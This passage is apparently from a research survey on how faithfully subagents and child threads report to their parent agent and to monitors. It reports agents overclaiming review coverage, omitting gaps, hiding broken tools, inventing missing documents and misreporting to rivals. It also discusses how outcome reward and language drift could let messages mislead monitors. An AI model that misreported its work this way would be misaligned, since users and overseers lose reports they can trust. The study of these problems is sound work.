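The record discloses the shortcut in 36 of the 40 threads (90%). In 10 of those 36 (about 28%), the return message also discloses it, so someone who reads only the messages learns of the shortcut in 10 of 40 cases (25%). In four threads, neither the record nor the message discloses it, which is a failure of reasoning faithfulness. In the other 26, the record discloses it but the message does not, which is a failure of report faithfulness if the shortcut mattered to the reader.

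A common score for monitors multiplies *sensitivity*, the share of shortcut threads that the monitor flags, by *specificity*, the share of other threads that it does not flag. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses this product as its main measure of monitorability. Suppose each monitor flags every disclosure it sees, but the record monitor also raises 6 false alarms and the message monitor raises 3. The last row shows the average result of flagging threads by coin toss.

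| Monitor | Shortcut threads flagged, of 40 | Other threads flagged, of 60 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the full record | 36 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Reads the message | 10 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Coin toss | 20 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The record monitor's score, the product of sensitivity and specificity, is more than three times the message monitor's, which is slightly below the coin's. The message monitor still has some use, because 10 of its 13 flags are correct, compared with 20 of the coin's 50. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from sensitivity, much as Mohammadi does, gives 0.80 for the record monitor, 0.20 for the message monitor and 0 for the coin. Testers should report sensitivity and specificity separately, because the product alone can hide the message monitor's advantage over the coin.

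### When the judge is wrong

Testers can rarely read thousands of records by hand, so they often use a language model as the judge. The judge's instructions can greatly affect its accuracy. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports, and it found 60% of those that human annotators had identified. When they gave the same model a structured procedure based on known kinds of misreporting, it found 87%, and the share of its flags that were correct rose from 79% to 91%.

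Judges can also be systematically lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's verdicts with hand coding on 99 claims. The model labeled 67% as supported, and the human coder labeled 36% as supported. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.185. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

The disclosure rate in a hint test depends heavily on what counts as disclosure. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. Text patterns alone gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%, and adding a panel of language models raised it to 82.6%. A separate model, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and the separate model gave 53.9%, mainly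 because the reasoning often mentioned the opinion without clearly relying on it. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under one method and seventh under the other, so disclosure rates from different studies are hard to compare.

Combining judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tried five combinations of monitor model and prompt. Even when a flag from any one of the five counted as a detection, the detection rate for implicit influence on everyday choices reached only 27%.

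If a tester knows how often a judge errs, a standard formula can correct the overall rate. Let p be the share of messages that the judge flags, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the corrected rate as

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

with q₀ and q₁ estimated from a set of cases whose correct labels are known. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 20% of messages, the corrected rate is 0.15/0.55, or about 27%. The correction works for the total but can't identify which messages the judge got wrong.

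The reported defect rate is also unreliable when the judge misses most problems. According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that catches only a fifth of defects and raises no false alarms could report a rate of 10% when the true rate is 50%. On one batch, the judge in that study reported no defects, which left nothing to correct. A near-zero rate from a weak judge is therefore poor evidence that messages are faithful.

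### Separate evidence for each link

In November 2026, Li and colleagues argued from two experiments that faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence. The first used the security analyses described earlier, in which models looked for vulnerabilities in code. The researchers suppressed a pattern in one model's activations that was associated with identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed randomly chosen patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the computation.

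The jury of three language models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. Even with the reference answer, the jury matched the human label for only 42% of this model's analyses, while always guessing "correct" would have matched 53%. Across three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two human experts with the same material agreed moderately well, so the task was possible. The jury's failure was therefore not evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful.

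In the second experiment, a prompt attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor. In all 22 test cases, a monitor correctly identified whether the model had switched to that answer. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success didn't show that the reasoning had helped. Seven attempts to find a compact part of the model responsible for the switch failed. The experiment left open whether the reasoning was faithful.

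Neither experiment cleanly establishes one property and rules out the other, because the first has only partial evidence of faithfulness and the second uses a small, selected set of cases. They do support the narrower point that a monitor's success or failure can't replace a test of faithfulness. Li and colleagues accept that newer models will probably make better monitors, but a better monitor still wouldn't test the link between computation and reasoning.

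Under one proposed standard, a developer marks each link that a conclusion depends on as supported, unsupported or assumed. For a child thread, the links run from the computation to the record, from the record to the message, and from the message to the parent's answer or a monitor's verdict. If the developer has run only Test 1 and the messages passed, the developer can mark the link from record to message as supported but must mark the others as assumed. To present the messages as an account of how the model reached its results, the developer would have to state that the link from computation to record is an assumption and explain how someone could test it.

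## What tests of agents' reports have found

No published study appears to have compared the messages that threads return with the records of those threads in a model trained to spawn and join threads. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues listed the condensed summaries that child agents send to a parent as a subject for future work. The closest evidence concerns the final reports that agents give their users.

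Several studies of delegation evaluate delegated work without testing whether the reports on it are faithful. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to delegate to copies of itself. Before a child starts, the parent writes a weighted list of success criteria, and another copy of the model later scores the child's steps and the final state of its environment against that list. A child that did the work well but described it badly could still score highly. When Sun and colleagues trained their folding agent, a judge compared each return message with the branch's instructions to see whether the branch had strayed from its task, but did not compare the message with the branch's record. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct groups of agents, includes a prompt for rating whether a child's returned output is well formed and sufficiently complete,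 but a false message could meet both criteria.

Other researchers have trained single agents to condense their own history. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, reward an agent's summaries only for success on the final task. In a separate experiment, they kept the working agent fixed and changed the model that wrote its summaries. Success on a set of software tasks ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. That difference measures how useful the summaries were, which is a poor guide to their accuracy. For example, *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a summary that correctly recorded an unresolved syntax error but then proposed finishing without further action.

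### Claims to have read every file

The most detailed test of agents' reports is OverclaimBench, which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues presented in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026). The researchers planted defects in five folders of files, then gave the folders to agents to review. Each agent had to write a one-page brief and state how it had scoped its review.

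| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch operation checks permission only for the first account |
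| Check of a set of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning brief from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

The tasks were long but feasible. The largest came to about 381,000 tokens, 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models. Those eight ran in their makers' command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's program. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs.

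To measure coverage, a program found every line that occurred in only one of the task's files. A file counted as touched if the agent saw at least one of its unique lines in a tool result. A keyword search that returned one such line was therefore enough, but a directory listing that showed only the filename was not. The rule is deliberately generous, since it counts a long file as touched even if the agent didn't read most of it.

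Runs in which the agent touched every file needed no judge. For the others, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's final reply, any saved report and the measured coverage, and chose one of three labels. In an *overclaim*, the agent says explicitly that it read files in full when it had not touched at least one of them. In an *admission*, it discloses that the review was incomplete. In an *omission*, it does neither. Smyth and colleagues call both overclaims and omissions *misleading*.

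In one overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In one omission, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. In an exemplary admission, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the main gap was the 113 unread proofs in one folder.

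Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In those incomplete runs, the agent overclaimed 409 times, didn't mention the gap 213 times and admitted it 152 times. Its report was therefore misleading in 80.4% of incomplete runs and 54.6% of all runs. Among incomplete runs, the misleading rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Models also misled in different ways. All 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports contained an explicit false claim, while Grok-4.6 made 8 such claims and did not mention the gap 54 times. A checker that looked only for false statements would catch all of Opus 5's misleading reports but few of Grok-4.6's.

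Smyth and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by having it label every incomplete run eight times. All eight labels agreed in 91.1% of cases, and most disagreements were between overclaim and omission. This consistency rules out random variation as the source of the result, but the judge could still differ systematically from human readers. The generous coverage rule also misses some false claims. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half the lines. One GPT-5.6-sol run counts as complete even though it saw 57% of the lines in the proof task and reported reading all 240 proofs.

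The rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers chose large, interconnected collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. An agent reviewing five short files might rarely have gaps in its review to hide.

For a user, the practical question is whether a false claim of coverage conceals anything important. The runs missed planted defects at these rates:

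| Type of run | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Omission | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Overclaim | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admission | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Overclaiming runs missed defects about 1.8 times as often as runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, probably in part because many of them came from the proof task, where defects were hard to spot, but their readers at least knew the review was partial. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had entered their context, and 1.8% when they had not.

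Reading a file did not guarantee an accurate report on it. In a side experiment, the researchers gave a model one defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. The runs that approved the proof restated the faulty step in corrected form, without marking the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The records of these runs would show that the agent had opened the file, so a checker would have to compare the report with the file's contents to catch the error.

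### When agents had to delegate

Some agents delegated part of their reading without being told to. Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. Those runs can't isolate the effect of delegation, because the models chose when to delegate and their choices varied by task. Smyth and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models, again with 20 runs per model and task. In one condition, the prompt told the agent to "use subagents to carry out substantive portions of the work" and to combine their findings itself. In the other, the agent had to do all the work alone. Every agent complied, giving 600 runs in each condition.

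Delegation improved the reviews. On average, agents touched 97.3% of the files instead of 86.9% and read 87.3% of the lines instead of 67.0%. The share of planted defects they reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The published percentages convert to these counts:

| Outcome | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
| Left the gap undisclosed | 69 | 85 |
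| Claimed a complete review | 207 | 98 |
| All runs | 600 | 600 |

With delegation, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was incomplete, the agents rarely admitted it. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and ranged across individual models from 83% (Opus 5, based on only six incomplete reviews) to 100%. The increase was statistically clear for the Claude models. For the GPT models, the share was already above 90%, and delegation did not significantly reduce it.

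However, the averages imply that an incomplete review touched about 77% of its files when the agent worked alone and about 92% when it delegated. A parent could more easily overlook a gap of 8% than one of 23%, especially if a child was responsible for the missing files. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that delegation makes a model less candid about a gap it has noticed.

OverclaimBench does not show whether an error began with the parent or a child. Suppose a parent delegates a review of 100 files to five children and reports it complete, although five files were never opened. One child may have skipped five of its 20 files and returned "reviewed all 20", which the parent repeated. The child may instead have returned "reviewed 15 of 20", and the parent left that out. Or the parent may never have assigned the five files, in which case every child's message could be true. OverclaimBench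 treats these runs alike because it pools what the parent and children read, counts each file once and judges only the final report. The detailed delegation results in the paper's appendix use the same pooled measure and do not score the children's messages separately.

The definition of an overclaim is also harder to apply when a parent pools its children's results. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a claim that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. If a child falsely returns "reviewed all 20", the contradicting evidence is in the child's context. A parent that repeats the claim makes a false report, but the report is faithful to everything in the parent's own context.

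Researchers could make the missing comparison with the existing benchmark. The test software already collects each child's session to count its reads, so they could score the child's message against that session and then the parent's report against the messages.

### Reports from everyday coding work

OverclaimBench checks one kind of claim in purpose-built tasks. Yang and colleagues examined a wider range of claims in SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to log publicly. They drew 500 sessions at random, took at most one report from each, and kept the 435 reports that described work on a task. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result.

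Of the reports tested, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. In the part of the collection that Yang and colleagues used to test their detector, annotators could judge the faithfulness of nearly six claims per report. A report can therefore count as unfaithful even though most of its claims are correct.

Yang and colleagues identified the types of error by classifying 339 claims from a different collection, in which a user had challenged each claim and the agent had then conceded the point. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the category counts add up to more than 339.

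| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had sent its changes to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent said that a program omits its completion message in trial runs, and the user's trial run contained it |
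| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent called a new release healthy on the strength of a check on the old one |

These percentages count only errors that users noticed. Users soon find out when a program reported as fixed is still broken, but a wrong explanation may go unchallenged for months. The category for overstated success is still informative, because agents had often made real edits and passed tests, then reported an outcome that this work did not establish.

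In one of the cases, an application was producing no sound, and a delegated assessment suggested that one audio component might not be receiving a signal. The final report stated as fact that the component's output carried no audio data, though nothing in the record had isolated that component as the cause. It dropped the assessment's appropriate caution, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often parents do this.

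Yang and colleagues took these cases from a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. Of these episodes, 22.6% involved the agent reporting inaccurately on its own work. This is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with the 37.2%, which is a share of reports. The rate of episodes fell over time, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. Tang and colleagues merged subagents' output into the parent's turns, so a subagent's errors can't be separated from its parent's in their data either.

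Omissions are harder to interpret. Across 5,115 sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so the raw share of unmentioned actions is a weak warning sign.

### Reports after a tool fails

The studies so far mostly concern tasks that the agent could have completed. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents tasks that were impossible or obstructed, and recorded whether the agents told the user. They wrote 200 tasks and tested 11 models, with GPT-5 as the judge.

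When the file-reading tool was broken, agents answered without disclosing the failure in 62.5% of cases on average. When the file opened but lacked the information they needed, the figure was 76.4%. In another set of tasks, the requested file was unreadable but a similarly named one was beside it, and agents answered from the substitute without mentioning the switch 53.6% of the time. When asked to download a document that did not exist, agents invented one and saved it under the requested name, without marking it as synthetic, in 45.0% of cases.

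The averages combine very different rates. With the broken reading tool, GPT-4.1 hid the failure in 27.5% of cases and Kimi K2 in 97.5%. GPT-5 always disclosed that a nonexistent document was missing, but when the document existed and the download tool was missing, it did not disclose the problem in 72.5% of cases. Guo and colleagues call all of this deception, although their measure counts any mismatch between the report and the record, whatever the cause.

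Two changes to the instructions greatly reduced undisclosed failures in the three models that were tested further. Many tasks required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list. Removing that requirement cut the rate of undisclosed failures from 87.5% to 47.5% in one DeepSeek model, from 95.0% to 72.5% in Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% in GLM-4.5. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also lowered the rates, but they remained at 25% to 50%.

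### From reports to users to messages between threads

The same model often writes both agents' reports and the messages that threads return, so a habit of overstating work in the reports is a reason to expect it in the messages. But the circumstances differ too much to use any of the percentages above as an estimate for return messages.

Some of the differences should make a child thread's return message less likely to contain a false claim than a final report is, even if the model is no more careful. The thread usually gets a smaller job than the whole task, so it is more likely to finish and have no unfinished work to conceal. Its message may also contain one or two claims instead of six.

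OverclaimBench asked agents to describe the scope of their review, but AsyncThink's instructions don't require a child to report how much it searched. A child in such a system may therefore make fewer false claims about coverage but leave more gaps unmentioned. A fixed format could also lead to omissions if it has no place to report that a tool failed. The Countdown format avoids this by letting a child return without a solution.

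Return messages are also less likely to face the kind of challenge that exposed the errors in SWE-chat, where users ran the program, saw it fail and objected. Resolving the problem took 4.3 further user turns on average. If a parent thread continues from a child's message without objecting, the log of its reasoning could show no sign of trouble even if the messages were no more accurate than the reports that users disputed.

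How well these tests apply to a model also depends on its training. The Countdown model was trained from scratch on a search program's output and never learned to write reports for people, so tests of commercial assistants are weak evidence about it. Agent Swarm is more like those assistants because its children are general-purpose agents with tools. Kimi K2, which had the 97.5% rate in the broken-tool test, is an earlier model in the same family, though its successors may behave differently.

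A few studies examine messages between agents. In a game described in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent told another the values of several targets and then competed with it for the best ones. The rate of misreporting averaged 56.2% and ranged from 37.5% to 75.0% between runs. This shows that models will send each other false information when they gain from it. Child threads that share a reward with their parent don't compete with it, so the figure is a poor guide to how often they misreport.

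Summarising can weaken a restriction even when the summarising agent has no conflict of interest. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests whether a fixed restriction survives when one agent hands work to the next. In one condition, with a summary as the handoff, the restriction kept its force in 65.8% of 120 cases, and the receiving agent took the forbidden action in 30.8%. A return message could weaken a finding such as "do not deploy this version" in the same way.

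Information also gets lost when a parent agent instructs a subagent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examines agents that build software by giving written instructions to a coding subagent. In 29 of 292 builds, the parent had a necessary detail but didn't pass it on before the subagent wrote the code. A subagent missing such a detail can do the wrong work and still report accurately what it did.

False reports can also be pessimistic. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system that treats a worker's reported status as possibly wrong. The faults it lists include workers falsely reporting completion, reporting nonexistent obstacles, and calling feasible tasks impossible. A tester who samples only claims of success would miss the last two, as well as a mistaken "no solution" in Countdown.

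The loss can grow when agents summarise repeatedly. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models on passing along rules that an agent had worked out, and every model lost some of them. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when agents wrote each summary from the original record. When child threads can start their own children, a thread in the middle has only its children's messages to work from, so its return message is partly a summary of summaries.

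## What outcome reward teaches a child thread to report

An outcome reward does not score return messages separately. In Adaptive Parallel Reasoning, software checks the parent's final expression and gives the whole attempt one score. Training applies that score to everything the model wrote during the attempt, including its messages. Whether this makes the messages more accurate depends on how often a false message causes the parent to get the wrong answer.

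### One score for every token

Pan and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i gets the score rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's mean score and σ its standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and those of an attempt with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

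Pan and colleagues sampled five attempts per problem. Suppose three are correct and score 1, while two are wrong and score 0. Then the mean score μ is 0.6 and the standard deviation σ is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +0.82, and each wrong one about −1.22.

The children's tokens get the same number as the parent's. Lian and colleagues derive this for ThreadWeaver. The model generates each stretch of text cₘ from the context xₘ that precedes it, so the log-probability of the whole attempt is a sum over all the stretches in all the threads:

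log π(attempt) = Σₘ log π(cₘ | xₘ).

The training update is the advantage times the gradient of this sum, so the same advantage multiplies every term. This follows directly from rewarding the attempt as a whole.

Suppose that, in one of the three correct attempts, the Countdown child that started with 22 + 26 stopped after 12 of its 48 paths but returned "no solution; tried all 48 paths". The attempt still succeeds because another child found the answer, so every token of the false claim gets an advantage of +0.82. If a child in one of the wrong attempts had honestly returned "stopped after 12", each of those tokens would get −1.22.

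A single update like this is mostly luck, and luck averages out over many attempts. Suppose a child chooses between a false message, with probability p, and an honest one. Let F be the parent's success rate after the false message and H its success rate after the honest one. Leaving aside the division by σ, the average push towards the false message is proportional to

p(1 − p)(F − H).

If the parent succeeds equally often whether or not a child makes a false claim, the average push is zero. Outcome reward then doesn't systematically push the model to start making false claims, but it doesn't correct an existing habit of making them either. If all five attempts in the example contained the same false claim, the pushes would roughly cancel, since 3 × 0.82 is about the same as 2 × 1.22. If all five attempts had succeeded, every advantage would be zero, whatever the children had written.

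The factor p(1 − p) also matters, because a child that never writes "stopped after 12" gives training no examples of the phrase to reinforce, even if it would help the parent. The Countdown demonstrations contained no such accounts of failed work, so the model was unlikely to start producing them during reinforcement learning.

### What the reward favours, ignores and may punish

The difference between F and H also helps sort the contents of a message. The table covers the case where the main reward is for a correct final answer.

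| Content | Example | Likely effect of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the parent needs | A working expression, or a founding year | Favours accuracy, because an error usually costs the parent the answer |
| How the child got the result | Whether it derived an answer or copied a leaked one | None, unless the parent uses this information |
| Failed attempts | Openings already tried, or a refused request for a restricted file | None, unless the parent would otherwise repeat them |
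| Doubts | "Only one source gives this year" | Favours doubts that prevent errors, and punishes those that make the parent drop a correct answer |
| Admissions of incomplete work | "Stopped after 12 of 48" | Favours them if the parent then finishes the work, but may punish them if a grader marks them down |
| Extra length | A full list of sources | None by itself, but a penalty where tokens are limited or costly |

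The rows marked "none" include much of what a security monitor needs. A child thread could become very good at returning founding years without becoming any more likely to mention the restricted file.

ThreadWeaver's reward can penalize a child thread for a longer report. It adds a small bonus to correct attempts when parallel work shortens the longest path through the threads. The bonus is half of 1 − L/T, capped at 0.2, where L is the number of tokens on the longest path and T is the total. In a hypothetical case with L = 8,000 and T = 10,000, the bonus is 0.100. If the slowest child adds 500 tokens of caveats, L and T both grow by 500 and the bonus falls to about 0.095.

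Suppose all five attempts are correct and two of them contain the extra caveats, so that only the bonus separates them. GRPO's division by σ would scale this difference of 0.005 up to the earlier advantages of +0.82 and −1.22, so the caveats would count as heavily as a wrong answer. Lian and colleagues found that the division made training unstable for this reason, and removed it. Subtracting the mean alone gives advantages of about +0.002 and −0.003.

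Whether admitting a gap in the work lowers the reward depends on the grader. The wording of a report doesn't affect a program that checks a Countdown expression, but it can sway a person or model that rates reports. Smyth and colleagues suggest that such a grader may prefer a report that claims complete coverage to one that discloses a gap. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. This pressure would usually affect a child's message indirectly, because the grader sees the child's admission only if the parent repeats it.

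### A sender and a receiver with the same payoff

In game-theory terms, the child is a *sender* and the parent is a *receiver*. The child has information that the parent lacks, the parent acts on the child's message, and both get the same reward. The child can't gain by making the parent fail, so it lacks the incentive that led agents in the game described earlier to misreport the value of targets to their rivals.

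A shared payoff doesn't ensure that words keep their ordinary meanings, though. Suppose a child reports whether it found a solution by returning either "solved" or "stuck". If both sides reverse the meanings, the parent still understands every message and succeeds just as often, but an outsider who reads the words as English is wrong every time. With four possible findings and four words, there are 24 equally good codes, and only one matches English.

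In a model that already writes English, training is more likely to shift the meanings of words gradually than to swap the meanings of two words, because the parent would often fail while learning the swap. Suppose results a child marks "probably correct" are right 90% of the time, but the parent wastes its limited budget redoing them. If the child returns "confirmed" instead, the parent succeeds more often, so training favours the stronger word. The parent may then learn to treat "confirmed" as 90% certain. The two threads still coordinate well, but a monitor that reads "confirmed" will treat the result as checked.

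The parent and child usually run on the same model, so training can change how the model writes a word and how it interprets that word at the same time.

### Language drift in trained agents

Researchers call this kind of change *language drift* and have observed it in agents that started with ordinary language. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained one agent to translate French into English and another to translate English into German. They then joined the two so that the first agent passed its English text to the second. The first agent's reward was the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, and the second also kept learning. The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

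| Training after the agents were joined | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German translator learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, with task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with rewards for fluency and for matching an image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training on task reward alone improved the German by about 8 points but worsened the English by about 15. Training only the receiver achieved about three-quarters of the German improvement with no drift in the English. Task reward also didn't make the messages concise. The first agent had no incentive to stop and kept repeating tokens, so Lee and colleagues had to cap its messages at the length of the French sentence.

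Rewarding fluency helped, but a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. In this experiment, the image reward limited the drift by tying each message to what its sentence described, which raised both the English and German scores.

Success on the task can also hide drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) studies this problem with one agent that describes an object and another that reconstructs it. After joint training, the second agent correctly reconstructed some objects from incorrect descriptions. A parent thread could likewise get the right answer from a child's false statement.

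Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tried to separate what a message conveys from how it is worded. In their game, a speaker describes a target image so that a listener can pick it out from two. Training the speaker's captioning model directly on success in the game made it worse at English, so they froze that model, had it generate 20 captions, and trained a separate component to choose one. Speakers built this way communicated with people better than the alternatives they tried. A similar design could keep return messages in ordinary language, but it would not guarantee their truth, because the component could choose a false caption that still leads the listener to the right image.

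These experiments used small networks of older designs. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested three small Transformer models on school mathematics problems. They trained each model either to imitate worked solutions or to earn a reward for correct answers, with five runs per method. To measure readability, they gave three other models part of each reasoning text, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it led to.

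The Llama and Gemma models wrote texts that were harder to follow when trained with outcome reward than with imitation, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before training, while the other two solved less than 10%. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour. The results fit that hypothesis, but three models and one set of problems are limited evidence for it.

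Llama and Gemma runs trained on outcome reward also had more trouble reading one another's texts than runs trained by imitation did. Each run seems to have drifted in its own direction, so using a second copy trained on the same tasks to monitor the first may not solve the problem.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that outcome reward permits unlimited drift, because it depends only on the answer, and the reasoning can change without changing the answer. They further prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest achievable reward. This second result is less worrying than it sounds, because they measure drift over the reasoning and the answer together. If people answer a question wrongly 10% of the time, a model's drift score grows without limit as its own error rate approaches zero, even if its reasoning is in perfect English.

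They acknowledge that the proof doesn't require the reasoning to change, but argue that a model that solves problems people can't will need either different reasoning or different meanings for the same words. DeepSeek's experience partly supports them, where a penalty for mixing languages made its model's reasoning more readable but reduced its performance. Lee and colleagues' results show that a limit on drift need not reduce performance in practice. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best possible reward rather than what a particular training run achieves.

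None of these studies tested the messages that child threads return at a join. The risk probably depends on how far training can move the model. Pan and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, but gave the penalty a tenth of the weight they used for their single-threaded model. Their reinforcement learning lasted only 150 steps.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents' vocabulary by having them apply terms to the same events. The agents may then rely only on the terms they apply consistently. This reduced disagreement by 51% in fine-tuned language models. For monitoring, the test would also have to include a reader other than the parent and child, since those two can agree perfectly on a private meaning.

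### What reinforcement learning changed in Adaptive Parallel Reasoning

Adaptive Parallel Reasoning is a useful case because its training adjusts the messages between threads and its task has an exact answer. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%. It also raised the average number of child threads from 6.1 to 8.2 and total generated tokens by 52.5%. The accuracy gain could have come from more search, better search or better messages.

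To separate more search from better decisions, Pan and colleagues made the model start ten children both before and after reinforcement learning.

| Number of children | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 75.5% | 83.4% |
| Ten | 83.2% | 83.3% |

Just requiring ten children produced 7.7 of the 7.9 points gained from training. Pan and colleagues conclude that the main benefit came from using more computation. When the model chose tokens more randomly, accuracy with ten children rose a little more, from 80.1% to 81.9%, so training may have improved the search slightly.

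If the messages had become much more useful, accuracy with ten children should have risen too, so there is little evidence that outcome reward taught the children to report better. We can't tell from this result whether the messages became more or less faithful, because Pan and colleagues didn't compare them with the threads' records, and a false claim that doesn't change the answer doesn't affect accuracy.

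Countdown's narrow message format limits the ways a child's report can be wrong. If a child returns a false solution, the parent will probably lose the reward unless it detects the error. A child that misses a solution and returns no path is less likely to affect the score, because another child may find one.

Adding child threads weakens the training signal that discourages a child from overlooking a solution. Suppose one child misses the solution in its branch, and each of the others has an independent 30% chance of finding another. The others all fail about 17% of the time if there are five of them, and about 8% of the time if there are seven. Adding two children therefore makes the whole system more reliable, but it can also halve the chance that one child's mistake causes the system to fail, and so halve the training signal that would correct the mistake.

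Researchers could test this easily, because Pan and colleagues released their code, model and data, and a program can check every path in a four-number game. They could compare the child threads' messages with the true contents of their branches before and after reinforcement learning, using ten children each time. This would show whether misses had become more common.

### Training only some of the threads

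Sharing one score among all threads creates a problem of *credit assignment*, or working out which actions caused a result. A child that contributes nothing still gets the full advantage if another child solves the problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls this free-riding, and also argues that the signal for any one decision becomes harder to distinguish from noise as the record gets longer.

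*Kimi K2.5* cites ambiguous credit and unstable training as its reasons for freezing the children while the parent trains. It notes that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee flawless work by the children. Freezing prevents the final score from directly rewarding a child's false message, and it keeps the way the children use language from changing during this stage.

Freezing the children doesn't improve how they already report. They come from earlier versions of the model, which may overstate their work. The parent can also learn to write instructions that change what the children report. If "return only the answer" leads to correct results more often than "return the answer and any problems", training will favour the shorter instruction, and the children will disclose less even though their parameters haven't changed.

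*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) reviews systems that do the reverse, training the child and freezing its reader. In one, a subagent gathers documents for a frozen model, and the reward is 1 if that model answers correctly. The two can't develop a new code together, because only the subagent is learning. But the subagent may still learn to exploit the frozen model's weaknesses. For example, if that model tends to ignore hedged statements, the subagent could raise its reward by omitting the hedges.

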